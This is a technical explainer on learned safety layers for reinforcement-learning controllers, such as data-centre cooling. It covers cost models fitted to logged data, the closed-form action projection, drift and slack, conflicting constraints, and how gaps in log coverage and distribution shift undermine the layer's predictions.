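# Safety layers trained on logged data: learned cost models, action correction and distribution shift

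## Safety layers, logged data and distribution shift

A safety layer is a step between a controller and the machine it runs. It predicts whether each action the controller proposes will push some measured quantity past a limit. If so, it replaces that action with a nearby one that is predicted to stay within the limit. In a learned safety layer, the predictions come from a model fitted to data, often records of the machine running under an older controller.

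Data-centre cooling shows why an operator might want a safety layer trained on logged data. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, each with 10 or 11 air-cooling units. Each unit has an adjustable fan speed and water-valve opening. The air in the cold aisles, which the servers draw in, had to stay below 25°C. The operator had logged sensor readings and settings every five minutes, for about 20 months in one room and 15 in the other. Cooling takes 30 to 40 per cent of the energy in a typical data centre, and conventional controllers run conservatively to prevent overheating. A controller that ran closer to the temperature limit could save a lot of electricity, but it could also overheat the servers.

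Reinforcement learning is one way to find such a controller automatically. The *state* is the set of sensor readings at a given moment, and an *action* is a choice of settings. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the state to an action, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward over time. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) applied this method to the chiller plants of two live facilities. Their state was 50 measurements, their action was 12 settings, and their reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in five minutes.

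A reinforcement learning policy normally starts out close to random and improves by trying settings and observing the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that on a live plant this can mean overheating and server shutdowns. The policy can instead be trained in simulation, as Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes, but Zhan and colleagues argue that a faithful simulator of a server room is very hard to build. With a safety layer, the policy may still learn on the plant, while a model trained on the logs is meant to keep its actions within the limit.

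### Limits at every step and limits on totals

Written out, the plant is a Markov decision process. At step $t$ it is in state $s_t$, the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, the plant moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ follows. ("Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action, which for a real plant is an approximation.) The learner looks for the policy that maximises

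$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions $c(s,a)$ and a condition on them that the policy must meet. In the plant, the natural choice for $c(s,a)$ is the cold-aisle temperature that follows action $a$ in state $s$. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, call a measured quantity of this sort a safety signal.

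Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways of writing the condition. For safety layers the important difference is between a limit on the expected total cost,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

and a limit that holds at every step,

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le C \quad\text{for all } t.$$

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) reports that most early work on safe reinforcement learning enforced limits on totals or on probabilities, although many critical limits in practice apply at each step. If the plant behaves randomly, a per-step limit can mean that the average cost at each step stays below $C$ or, more strictly, that the cost stays below $C$ with probability one. An operator with a 25°C rule presumably means the stricter version.

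The two conditions can differ widely. Suppose that $c$ is 1 for each five-minute step above 25°C and 0 otherwise, that the budget is an average of three such steps a day, and that there is no discounting. A policy that keeps the room cool on nine days out of ten and lets it overheat for two and a half hours on the tenth meets this budget exactly, with 30 such steps over ten days, but no operator would accept it. The two conditions differ for any positive budget and coincide only when the budget is zero, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if positive costs have probability zero.

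A layer that corrects single actions suits the per-step limit because it needs only the current state, the proposed action and a prediction of the next reading. To judge an action against a limit on total cost, the layer would also need an estimate of the cost that the policy will incur afterwards. A *cost critic* provides this estimate by modelling total discounted future cost under a given policy.

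Looking one step ahead is enough only if some available action can still keep the next reading under the limit. This may not hold in a room full of hot equipment, where the temperature responds slowly to cooling. Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to physical systems in which an adjustment over one or a few steps suffices. They also have the layer enforce a stricter limit than the real one, such as 24.5°C instead of 25°C, so that corrections begin early.

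### Why a penalty in the reward comes too late

A simpler idea is to do without the layer and subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the temperature passes the limit:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[c(s,a)>C].$$

The problem arises early in learning. Until the first violation, $r'=r$ on every step the learner has experienced, so the algorithm makes the same updates it would make without a penalty. Dalal and colleagues point out that the learner must then break the limit repeatedly before the penalty propagates back, through its estimates of future reward, to the earlier actions that led to the violations.

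The penalty could start some distance before the limit. The same researchers tried this in four simulated tasks in which a policy steers a ball or a spaceship between boundaries. They tested six widths of penalty zone, with ten runs for each. With every width, a substantial share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best width varied from task to task without a clear pattern. They kept the size of the penalty fixed, so a better-tuned penalty might have done better, but tuning it on a live plant would itself cause violations.

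Penalties seem to work better when the policy learns from logs rather than on the plant. Zhan and colleagues used a reward with a smooth temperature penalty that starts to grow below the threshold. Their policy, trained entirely on logged data, ran in the production rooms for over 2,000 hours without a safety violation. But a penalty doesn't check each action before it is taken, and training on logs doesn't add such a check. For example, on the group's small testbed with a stricter 22°C limit, a policy trained with conservative Q-learning, a standard algorithm for logged data, saved energy but did poorly on thermal safety.

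### From the log to the executed action

A safety layer checks each action as the agent takes it. It uses a *cost model* $\hat c(s,a)$, which predicts the safety signal after action $a$ in state $s$. Engineers fit this model to logged data, a fixed record of triples $(s,a,s')$ that give the state, the action and the state that followed. Dalal and colleagues, for example, chose a model that is linear in the action, so computing the correction takes little work.

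In operation, the policy proposes an action $a$ and the layer evaluates $\hat c(s,a)$. If the prediction is within the limit, the action passes unchanged. If not, the layer solves

$$a_{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{a'}\ \lVert a'-a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat c(s,a')\le C$$

and sends the result to the plant. This step is a *projection*: it picks the closest action that satisfies the constraint. Say the layer enforces 24.5°C, the policy proposes a fan speed of 40 per cent, and the model predicts 24.9°C at that speed and 0.05°C less for each further percentage point. The layer then executes 48 per cent. It doesn't choose 60 per cent, which would also be safe by the model's prediction but would waste more of the energy the policy is trying to save.

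*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two other corrections alongside projection. Action masking restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses, and action replacement substitutes a safe action, for instance from a fallback controller, without searching for the one closest to the policy's choice. Luo and colleagues' system worked much like masking. Every five minutes it sampled 100,000 candidate settings, discarded those with a predicted violation and chose among the rest. Projection usually changes the policy's choice least, but the corrected policy may earn less reward than the original, as Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, where they use projection in a control framework for data centres.

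All of these corrections require a way to evaluate whether an action is safe in a given state. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* lists this as an assumption of methods with hard guarantees. A learned layer can only estimate whether an action is safe. Luo and colleagues state that their filter respects the limits on measured quantities if the prediction model is correct. Most of the ways a learned layer can fail come from errors in its predictions.

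The executed action also matters for later learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves open whether a critic should learn from the proposed action, the executed one or both, but notes that only the executed action changes the world. In the plants described by Luo and colleagues, the building's management system ran safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. A cost model fitted to logged requests and actual outcomes would then learn the wrong relation between settings and outcomes.

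Engineers can fit the cost model once, before the policy takes its first live action, and then leave it fixed, as Dalal and colleagues did. They can also use *joint training*, which keeps updating the model on new experience while the policy learns; the survey by Zhao and colleagues describes several such methods. A model trained once on logs is ready on the first day but reflects only what happened under the old controller. Joint training gives the model data from wherever the new policy goes, but there may be little of it at first, and the policy keeps changing while the model learns. Luo and colleagues took an intermediate approach, retraining their model every day on all the data collected up to that day.

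### Three kinds of distribution shift

A log's *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions recorded in it. It may be a person, a program or another learned policy, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) allows for it being unknown. It is often unknown in industrial logs. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the behaviour policy as possibly any combination of manual operation and supervisory control. This is less of a problem for a one-step cost model than it may seem, because the model has to predict what follows from an action, regardless of why the old controller picked it.

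*Coverage* matters much more. It is how well the logged data represent the states and actions at which the layer will query the model. A long log can have poor coverage. Zhan and colleagues had about 180,000 and 140,000 samples from their two rooms, yet they describe the coverage as quite narrow, because conventional controllers had generated the data. In one two-day test under those controllers, several fans ran at almost constant speed for long periods.

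*Distribution shift* is a difference between the states, actions or dynamics in the training data and those the model meets in use. One can read the three possibilities off the probability of a single logged triple,

$$p(s,a,s')=d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs and $\pi$ is the policy in charge. Each factor can change.

A policy that runs the fans more slowly may hold the room at temperatures that never occurred under the old, conservative controller. Outside events can also create new conditions. Zhan and colleagues recorded an episode in which the load on one server rack dropped sharply and then rose again. If the log contains no such swing, the model has to extrapolate.

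**New actions in familiar states.** The rule-based controller in Luo and colleagues' plants was deterministic, and many of its settings stayed the same throughout the log. Such a log might contain hundreds of warm afternoons at medium load, all with the same chilled-water setpoint, so it would not show what happens when a new policy proposes a setpoint two degrees higher. Luo and colleagues found that their models often predicted from the state alone, which gave a good fit because the actions hardly varied. Such a model would be useless in a safety layer because it would predict the same temperature for every correction.

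**Changed dynamics.** Mineral scale, biofilm and dirt build up on a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years and reduce its capacity, so the same settings remove less heat under the same conditions. Cleaning reverses this at once. After either change, a model trained on the earlier log makes wrong predictions, even if the log had perfect coverage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) explains that when the dynamics change, a safety layer built on a dynamics model makes inaccurate one-step predictions, and its corrected action may not actually be safe.

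Sensor drift, which Luo and colleagues also encountered, is a borderline case. The plant behaves as before and only the readings change. In a model that uses readings as its state, drift appears as a change in dynamics. It is arguably worse for safety than a real change in dynamics, because the layer can keep the reading below 25°C while the air is warmer than that.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) use the term more narrowly. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, they find that the field defines distribution shift inconsistently, and they reserve the term for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the data. Under their definition, a newly learned policy that reaches states and actions with little logged data in an unchanged plant has a data-coverage problem rather than a distribution shift. The distinction is useful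 even if the term is used broadly, because the two problems have different remedies. More varied logs help with new states and actions, but data logged before a change in the plant, such as a heat exchanger clogging, cannot reveal that change.

Whether an operator should rely on a learned layer then depends on the answers to several questions. How does one fit a cost model simple enough to correct actions in real time, and what data must the log contain for that to work? How do gaps in the log lead to unsafe actions, and does training the model together with the policy close those gaps or create new ones? How often do learned layers keep the system within its safety limits in tests, and how much do they reduce reward? How much do deliberately pessimistic predictions and later adaptation help if the log is the only data available, or if the plant changes after deployment?

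## A linear cost model and the action correction it allows

Dalal and colleagues predict the next reading of a safety signal as the current reading plus a weighted sum of the settings in the action:

$$\hat c(s,a)=\bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a.$$

Here $\bar c(s)$ is the current reading, which must be part of the state, and $g(s)$ is a vector with one entry per setting. Each entry is a sensitivity, the amount the signal rises when that setting increases by one unit. A neural network computes the sensitivities from the state, so the prediction is linear in the action but can depend on the state in a complicated way. For example, extra fan speed may cool a hot room faster than a mild one, and the network can learn this.

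A log contains no sensitivities, only readings before and after each action. The network learns from these by minimising the squared prediction error over the logged transitions,

$$\min_w \sum_{(s,a,s')}\Big(\bar c(s')-\big[\bar c(s)+g(s;w)^\top a\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights. If there are several safety signals, each gets its own network.

The safety layer has to predict only the measurements that have limits, which is a much smaller task than modelling the whole plant. A full dynamics model of the chiller plants in Luo and colleagues' work would have to predict all 50 measurements.

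The loss also doesn't contain the probability that the old controller would choose $a$. Methods that estimate a new policy's long-run performance from logs often need that probability to reweight the logged outcomes towards the actions the new policy is more likely to choose, but one-step predictions don't need this reweighting. However, if an operator turned up the fans because of something the sensors don't record, such as a phone call about a coming load, the estimated effect of the fans will include part of the load's effect.

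### Deriving the correction

With the linear model in the constraint, the projection becomes

$$\min_{a'}\ \tfrac12\lVert a'-a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a'\le C.$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ to the constraint and form the Lagrangian

$$L(a',\lambda)=\tfrac12\lVert a'-a\rVert^2+\lambda\big(\bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a'-C\big).$$

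At the solution the derivative with respect to $a'$ is zero, which gives $a'=a-\lambda g(s)$. The solution must also satisfy $\lambda\,(\bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a'-C)=0$. So either the multiplier is zero and the proposal passes unchanged, or the corrected action sits exactly on the limit. In the second case, substituting $a-\lambda g$ for $a'$ gives $\bar c+g^\top a-\lambda\, g^\top g=C$, which one can solve for $\lambda$. A single formula covers both cases:

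$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top a+\bar c-C}{g^\top g}\right),\qquad a_{\text{exec}}=a-\lambda g.$$

Because the objective is a convex quadratic and the constraint is linear, these conditions guarantee the global optimum.

Suppose the signal is 0.85, the limit is 0.90, the sensitivities are (0.2, 0.1) and the policy proposes (0.8, 0.4). The predicted change is $0.2\times0.8+0.1\times0.4=0.20$, so the predicted signal is 1.05, which is 0.15 too high. Since $g^\top g=0.05$, the multiplier is $0.15/0.05=3$. The layer executes $(0.8,0.4)-3\,(0.2,0.1)=(0.2,0.1)$, and the new prediction is $0.85+0.04+0.01=0.90$, which is at the limit. The first setting changes twice as much as the second because it has twice the effect. Lowering only the first setting would also meet the limit, but it would have to drop by 0.75, whereas correcting both moves the action a distance of about 0.67.

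The correction reduces both settings in this example because the proposal points in the same direction as $g$, but other proposals can give a different result. If the policy proposes (0.8, −0.4) instead, the prediction is 0.97, the multiplier is 1.4 and the layer executes (0.52, −0.54), which moves the second setting further from zero.

Dalal and colleagues implement the correction in three lines of code that take negligible time to run. The formula is also differentiable almost everywhere, so a learning algorithm can pass gradients through the layer to the policy.

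### Several limits, and limits that no action can meet

When there are several safety signals, Dalal and colleagues compute a multiplier for each and apply only the correction with the largest multiplier. They assume that at most one constraint is *active*, meaning that at most one limit determines the closest safe action. They argue that this is reasonable for an object moving among obstacles, because only one obstacle is nearest at any moment.

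The shortcut can fail even when the proposal breaks only one limit. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) shows that correcting the violated constraint alone gives the exact projection if $g_i^\top g_j\ge0$, where $g_i$ belongs to the violated constraint and $g_j$ to any other. If the product is negative, the correction raises the other signal and may push it over its own limit. In the earlier example with the proposal (0.8, −0.4), suppose a second signal also reads 0.85, with a limit of 0.90 and sensitivities (0, −0.1). Its predicted reading is 0.89 under the proposal but 0.904 after the correction. The closest action that respects both limits is (0.5, −0.5), which the one-constraint formula cannot find. Air temperature and air pressure in a cooling system could conflict in this way, since a higher fan speed may lower the temperature and raise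 the pressure.

Another difficulty arises when the proposed action breaks several limits at once, because the layer corrects only the constraint with the largest multiplier. The multiplier is the predicted excess divided by $g^\top g$, so it depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a pressure and a temperature are both predicted to exceed their limits. Recording the pressure in pascals instead of kilopascals multiplies its excess by a thousand and its $g^\top g$ by a million, so its multiplier falls to a thousandth of its former value. The layer may then correct the temperature instead and leave the pressure too high. The published proof has a gap here because it relies on the unproved assumption that any limit the corrected action satisfies had a zero multiplier under the original proposal. Choosing the constraint with the largest $\lambda\lVert g\rVert$, which is the distance the action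 has to move, removes the dependence on units. The flaw probably made no difference in the original experiments, where every signal was a distance to a wall and the sensitivities were presumably of similar size.

An exact solution takes little computation if the action has few dimensions. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) corrects the three torques on a simulated quadrotor subject to five linear constraints, four on tilt and one on stability. At most three independent constraints can be active at once in three dimensions, so there are 26 combinations to try, each with a closed-form solution. The computation is fast enough to run at every step in thousands of parallel simulations.

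Neither the shortcut nor the exact method helps if no safe action exists. With a single limit and no bounds on the settings, a safe action always exists unless $g=0$, because the layer can move the action as far as necessary in the direction of $-g$. Real actuators have bounds, so a safe action may not exist. Suppose the signal is already 1.00, the limit is 0.90 and the sensitivities are only (0.02, 0.01). The formula changes a proposed action of (0, 0) to (−4, −2). If each setting has to stay between −1 and 1, the lowest reading the model can predict is 0.97, which is still above the limit.

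Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, use the same linear model to keep three simulated agents from colliding. They note that a system can reach a state from which it cannot recover, even if a valid correction existed at every earlier step. Their layer therefore allows a predicted excess $\epsilon_j\ge0$ over each limit but charges heavily for it:

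$$\min_{a',\epsilon}\ \lVert a'-a\rVert^2+\rho\sum_j\epsilon_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c_j(s)+g_j(s)^\top a'\le C_j+\epsilon_j.$$

If a safe action exists and the penalty weight $\rho$ is large enough, the answer is the same as before. If none exists, the layer still returns an action, and a large $\rho$ keeps the total predicted excess small. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) takes a similar approach to robots surrounded by obstacles, where the constraints often conflict. It aims to minimise violations rather than guarantee that a safe action always exists. When there is no safe action, the quadrotor layer of Cesareo and colleagues would instead execute the policy's uncorrected action, clamped to the actuators' range. That seems a poor choice when the danger is greatest, although their tests never triggered it.

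### Where a straight line fails

For one signal, the linear model divides the possible actions into two half-spaces, one safe and one unsafe. Zhao and colleagues object that most real systems satisfy neither this condition nor the linear dynamics behind it. For example, a car driving straight at a post can avoid it by steering left or right, so the safe steering angles form two separate ranges with an unsafe one between them. Because steering left and right lower the danger equally, the best linear sensitivity to steering is about zero, and a layer using it would brake but never steer.

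The error from assuming linearity depends on the system and the time step. Over a short step, a smooth signal usually responds almost linearly to modest changes in the action, and Dalal and colleagues note that engineers routinely use linear approximations in aircraft design. But the layer makes its largest corrections when the proposed action is far from safe, and the curvature missing from the linear model has the most effect on those corrections.

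How an engineer defines the signal can also cause problems. Dalal and colleagues suggest that two interacting limits could be modeled as a single signal, such as the distance to the nearer of two walls. In rudimentary tests on their simplest task, this worked about as well as separate signals. *Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries* (2025) describes a problem with another combined measure, $1-x^2$, for a mass pushed back and forth between walls at −1 and 1. The measure's slope is zero in the middle, so a safety condition built on it has no influence over the mass there, however fast the mass is moving. The paper fixes this by returning to two separate constraints.

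### Drift

Setting $a=0$ in the model gives $\hat c(s,0)=\bar c(s)$, so the model predicts that a zero action never changes the signal. For a server room where the action is fan speed, it predicts that the temperature stays constant with the fans off.

A proper first-order expansion around the zero action would be

$$c(s,a)\approx c(s,0)+\nabla_a c(s,0)^\top a,$$

and the model replaces $c(s,0)$, the reading that would follow a zero action, with $\bar c(s)$, the reading now. The difference between the two is the *drift*, control theory's name for whatever the system does when nobody acts on it.

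If the logged actions average zero in every state, omitting the drift has little effect on the fitted sensitivities, because positive and negative actions balance out and the drift is not attributed to either. But actions in industrial logs rarely average zero. For example, a room might warm by 0.3°C per step with the fans off and cool by 0.01°C for each percentage point of fan speed. If the fans always ran near 40 per cent, the logged temperature falls by about 0.1°C per step. Fitting the model without drift then gives a sensitivity of −0.0025°C per percentage point, a quarter of the true size. If a new policy proposes 20 per cent, the model predicts 0.05°C of cooling, but the room actually warms by 0.1°C at that speed.

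A simple fix is to have the network output one more number, $b(s)$, and predict $\bar c(s)+b(s)+g(s)^\top a$. The derivation above still holds with $\bar c+b$ in place of $\bar c$. Cesareo and colleagues include such a term in their quadrotor layer. It contains everything in the tilt prediction that doesn't depend on the torque, but they calculate it from known physics instead of learning it.

Padmanabhan and Ornik (2025), in *Ignore Drift, Embrace Simplicity*, steer simulated systems towards a target using a model that leaves out drift. They prove, under assumptions on the system and its inputs, that the error shrinks towards zero as they recompute the control at shorter intervals. This result is less reassuring for a safety layer, because acting more often also reduces the effect of each action. If the action sets a velocity, drift and control both shrink in proportion to the step length,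 so their ratio stays the same. If the action sets a force, its effect on position after one step shrinks with the square of the step length, so drift becomes relatively more important.

### How much slack inertia requires

Dalal and colleagues' simulated tasks differ in whether the policy controls velocity or force. In their two Ball tasks, the policy sets the ball's velocity directly, so a zero action means no movement. In their two Spaceship tasks, it sets the thrust, and a spaceship with its engines off keeps coasting towards the wall. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) covers the same two cases, an object whose velocity the controller sets and one whose acceleration it sets. In the second case, the input appears in the second derivative of position but not in the first.

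In a made-up example, a spaceship approaches a wall at 0.4 units per second, the layer acts every 0.1 seconds, and full thrust changes the speed by 1 unit per second every second. The ship coasts 0.04 units during one step. Full reverse thrust shortens that distance by only 0.005 units, so no action at the last moment can prevent a collision.

With no drift term, the layer doesn't respond to this coasting at all until the ship's position has passed the limit the layer enforces. From then on the formula demands an action whose predicted effect brings the ship back inside within one step. Because thrust has so little effect per step, that action is usually more than the engines can deliver, and the ship in practice applies full reverse thrust. Whether it stops in time depends on the slack, the gap between the enforced limit and the real one. The slack has to cover up to one step of coasting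 plus the braking distance,

$$\text{slack}\ \gtrsim\ v\,\Delta t+\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the speed towards the wall, $\Delta t$ the step length and $b$ the strongest available deceleration. At 0.4 units per second the ship needs 0.12 units. At 0.2 units per second it needs only 0.04. A fixed slack therefore protects up to a certain speed and not beyond it, and below that speed it wastes space.

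Control engineers often make the margin depend on the state instead. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds the braking distance to a fixed safety margin, and sets it to zero when the vehicle and the obstacle are moving apart. It also states a general condition for systems controlled in discrete steps. If $h$ is the remaining margin, the condition is

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(s_t),$$

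where $\gamma$ here is a number between 0 and 1 and not the discount factor. A value of 0.5 allows each step to use up at most half of the remaining margin. The constraint of Dalal and colleagues corresponds to $\gamma=1$, which lets a single step use all of it. In the worked example, $\gamma=0.5$ would cap the next reading at 0.875 rather than 0.90. This needs only a change to the limit in the formula, and it would slow the approach to the boundary. On its own it wouldn't fix the missing drift.

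Including the drift doesn't make one-step prediction sufficient either. Cesareo and colleagues' layer has a drift term, solves its projection exactly and found a feasible correction in every test. It produced no violations on the training trajectory, but when the quadrotor started far from its reference path, it tilted up to 99.9°, past its 60° limit. The cause isn't clear, but the case shows that an action can satisfy every predicted constraint and still leave the system outside its limits.

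### The general network they rejected

Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible model, a network that takes the state and the action together and outputs the predicted signal. Such a model can represent curved responses and drift. But it has no closed-form correction, so they searched for the corrected action by gradient descent on

$$\tfrac12\lVert a'-a\rVert^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\max\big(0,\ \hat c_i(s,a')-C_i\big),$$

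with fixed penalty weights $\lambda_i$.

The search did turn unsafe actions into safe ones, but it was abandoned for practical reasons. It has to run every time the policy chooses an action, which is slow and awkward to implement inside a network. Some settings affect the signal far more than others, so the gradients differ by orders of magnitude and the search is unstable unless the step size is chosen carefully. The search may also stop at a local minimum, whereas the linear formula always gives the global minimum for its own model. Each constraint also adds a penalty weight to tune.

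Dalal and colleagues argue from these reasons that solving an approximate problem exactly is more dependable than solving a more accurate one approximately. None of the reasons concerns prediction accuracy, and they don't report how the two models compare on it. Their argument is probably right for smooth systems with short steps. It is much less clear in cases like the car and the post, where the linear model cannot represent the correct manoeuvre.

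There is also a compromise. One can train the general network and then linearise it around each proposed action:

$$\hat c(s,a)+\nabla_a\hat c(s,a)^\top(a'-a)\le C.$$

The same closed form applies, with the gradient in place of $g$, and the prediction at the proposed action already includes the drift. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2019 method that uses this approach with a learned function of long-run cost, and warn that the linearisation error is often too large to ignore. They also describe a later layer that again corrects actions by gradient descent on a learned cost function.

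### Four simulated tasks

In the Ball tasks, the policy steers a ball in one or three dimensions towards a target that jumps to a new random position every two seconds during a 30-second episode. The policy earns up to 1 point per step for keeping the ball close to the target. The ball has to stay between 0 and 1 in each dimension. The layer adds a slack of 0.1 on each side, so it enforces a range of 0.1 to 0.9.

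In the Spaceship tasks, the policy fires two thrusters to reach a fixed target, either in a corridor between two parallel walls or in a diamond-shaped arena with four walls. It earns points only for reaching the target, which is worth 1,000. The corridor is 1 unit wide, and the slack is 0.05. In all four tasks, crossing a boundary ends the episode.

For each task, Dalal and colleagues logged 1,000 episodes in which the ball or spaceship started at a random place and took random actions. They fitted one sensitivity network per wall, each with a single hidden layer of 10 neurons, and left them fixed afterward because further training during policy learning did not help. They trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They compared plain DDPG, DDPG with the best reward penalty they had tried, and DDPG with the safety layer,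 running each with ten random seeds. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

With the safety layer, none did, in any of the ten runs of any task. The other two versions accumulated many violations.

The layer also improved the reward. Plain DDPG reached a reasonable score in the one-dimensional Ball task, but in the three-dimensional task only its best runs did. The penalty helped in both, but DDPG with the layer learned much faster and finished with the highest score. The contrast was greater in the Spaceship tasks, where plain DDPG never found a reasonable policy and adding the penalty lowered its scores further, to strongly negative values. With the layer, DDPG quickly learned to reach the target.

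Part of this advantage comes from the rules of the tasks. A spaceship that hits a wall goes back to the start, usually without any reward, so an unprotected policy has few successes to learn from. The layer keeps each episode going until the ship happens to reach the target. The benefit would probably be smaller, and there might even be a loss, in a task where violations don't cut episodes short or where the best route runs close to the limit.

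In videos of the corridor task, the layer corrected the policy less often as training went on, which suggests that the policy gradually learned the layer's evasive manoeuvres. Cesareo and colleagues found related evidence with their quadrotor. When they switched the layer off after training, the policy still followed its training path with an average sideways error of 0.06 to 0.07 metres, compared with 0.16 metres for a policy trained without a layer. These errors measure tracking accuracy and are only weak evidence of how often the policy would break the tilt limit without the layer.

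The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 logging episodes per task, in which random actions could, and presumably sometimes did, drive the ball or the ship over a boundary. It covers only the evaluation episodes. Dalal and colleagues compare the end of an episode to a conservative backup controller taking over, which is fair if the plant has such a controller and it takes over in time. Training episodes can also be riskier than evaluation episodes because DDPG normally adds random noise to its actions while it learns. In Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm for their own layer, the noise is added after the projection, so it can push a corrected action back over the limit.

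These tasks also suit the linear model unusually well. The distance from the ball to a wall changes by velocity times time, so the network has to learn little more than a constant. This helps to explain why 10 neurons were enough. The only state noise Dalal and colleagues describe was in the target's position in the Ball tasks, so the layer received exact distances to the walls, without the lag or error of a real temperature sensor. The experiments show that a very small model and a three-line correction can prevent every violation during evaluation if the signal is smooth and directly measured, the slack is sufficient and the dynamics stay the same. The Spaceship results show that this can work despite inertia and a missing drift term, at least at the speeds the ships reached.

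These results are weaker evidence about harder systems. For example, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, got more mixed results from a layer of the same design on a cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor. The model was also trained on random actions from random starting points, and few operators would allow anyone to collect such data on a live plant. That data may have mattered more than how well the model fit, since Dalal and colleagues found that a lower prediction error didn't necessarily make the layer safer.

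## What the logged data must contain

Dalal and colleagues reached that conclusion by comparing two ways of collecting data. The ball or spaceship either took a new random action at every step or held one random action for a whole episode. Holding the action gave the model a lower regression error, but the safety layer built on that model performed worse. The paper gives no figures for either difference.

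Validation error measures how well the model predicts the readings that follow actions like those in the log. The layer has to predict how the reading would change if it executed a different action, which requires the right sensitivities. A model can fit every logged transition closely and still get these sensitivities wrong.

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) show an extreme case in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*. They trained an LSTM, a standard network for predicting sequences, on a building's operating records. It fitted the training data better than the two models they compared it with, but predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on. People heat in winter and cool in summer, so even several years of records may contain no example of heating on a hot day.

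Dalal and colleagues attribute their result to exploration, since taking random actions at each step gave the model more varied experience. That's plausible, but they didn't isolate the cause. Holding an action also changes which positions the ball or ship visits, how soon it hits a wall and how closely its action is tied to its state.

### One action per state

Suppose the old controller always chose the same action $\mu(s)$ in state $s$. The log then contains readings for that action only. If some model $\hat c(s,a)$ fits these readings, so does

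$$\hat c(s,a)+h(s)^\top\big(a-\mu(s)\big)$$

for any function $h$, because the added term is zero on every logged action. The two models' sensitivities differ by $h(s)$, which can be anything, and no amount of further data from the same controller will settle which model is right.

The linear cost model has this problem whenever there are two or more settings. In the earlier example, the signal is 0.85, the limit is 0.90 and the true sensitivities are (0.2, 0.1). If the log contains only the action (0.8, 0.4) in this state, it shows a rise of 0.20, which sensitivities of (0, 0.5) fit equally well. A layer using them would change the action to (0.8, 0.1) and predict a reading of exactly 0.90, but the actual reading would be 1.02.

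With a single setting, the linear model gives a unique answer only because it has no drift term. Estimating a drift term as well requires at least one more independent action than there are settings. Luo and colleagues' chiller plants have 12 settings, so the data would need at least 13 independent actions in each kind of state.

A network can combine information from similar states, so the log doesn't need to contain 13 actions taken in exactly the same state. But this helps only if the actions varied for some reason other than the state. If the fans ran faster only when the room was hotter, a network trained on the log can't separate the effect of the fans from the effect of the heat.

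Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested how much this matters on a working server floor. They trained three linear models and let each one control the floor for about a day:

- The first model learned from three hours of deliberate exploration. Each fan speed and valve opening followed its own random walk, within a range that past records suggested was safe and with a cap on the change per 30-second step.
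- The second learned from a week of records from the existing controllers, which was 56 times as much data.
- The third learned from three hours under a controller that always chose the best action according to its current model.

When temperature and pressure were close to their targets, the model trained on random exploration had the lowest average cost for fan power and water, at 110.2, compared with 117.9 for the model trained on the week of records and 140.4 for the third model. Temperature and pressure strayed furthest from their targets under the model trained on the week of records. Water temperature and server load differed between the test days, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the ranking was the same in all four combinations of high and low water temperature and load.

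Lazic and colleagues suggest that the week's records were of little value because the existing controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. A model could therefore predict the air temperature from the water temperature without accounting for the fans and valves. The third model's data covered a wider range of settings than the week's records but contained no exploratory actions, which suggests that range alone isn't enough.

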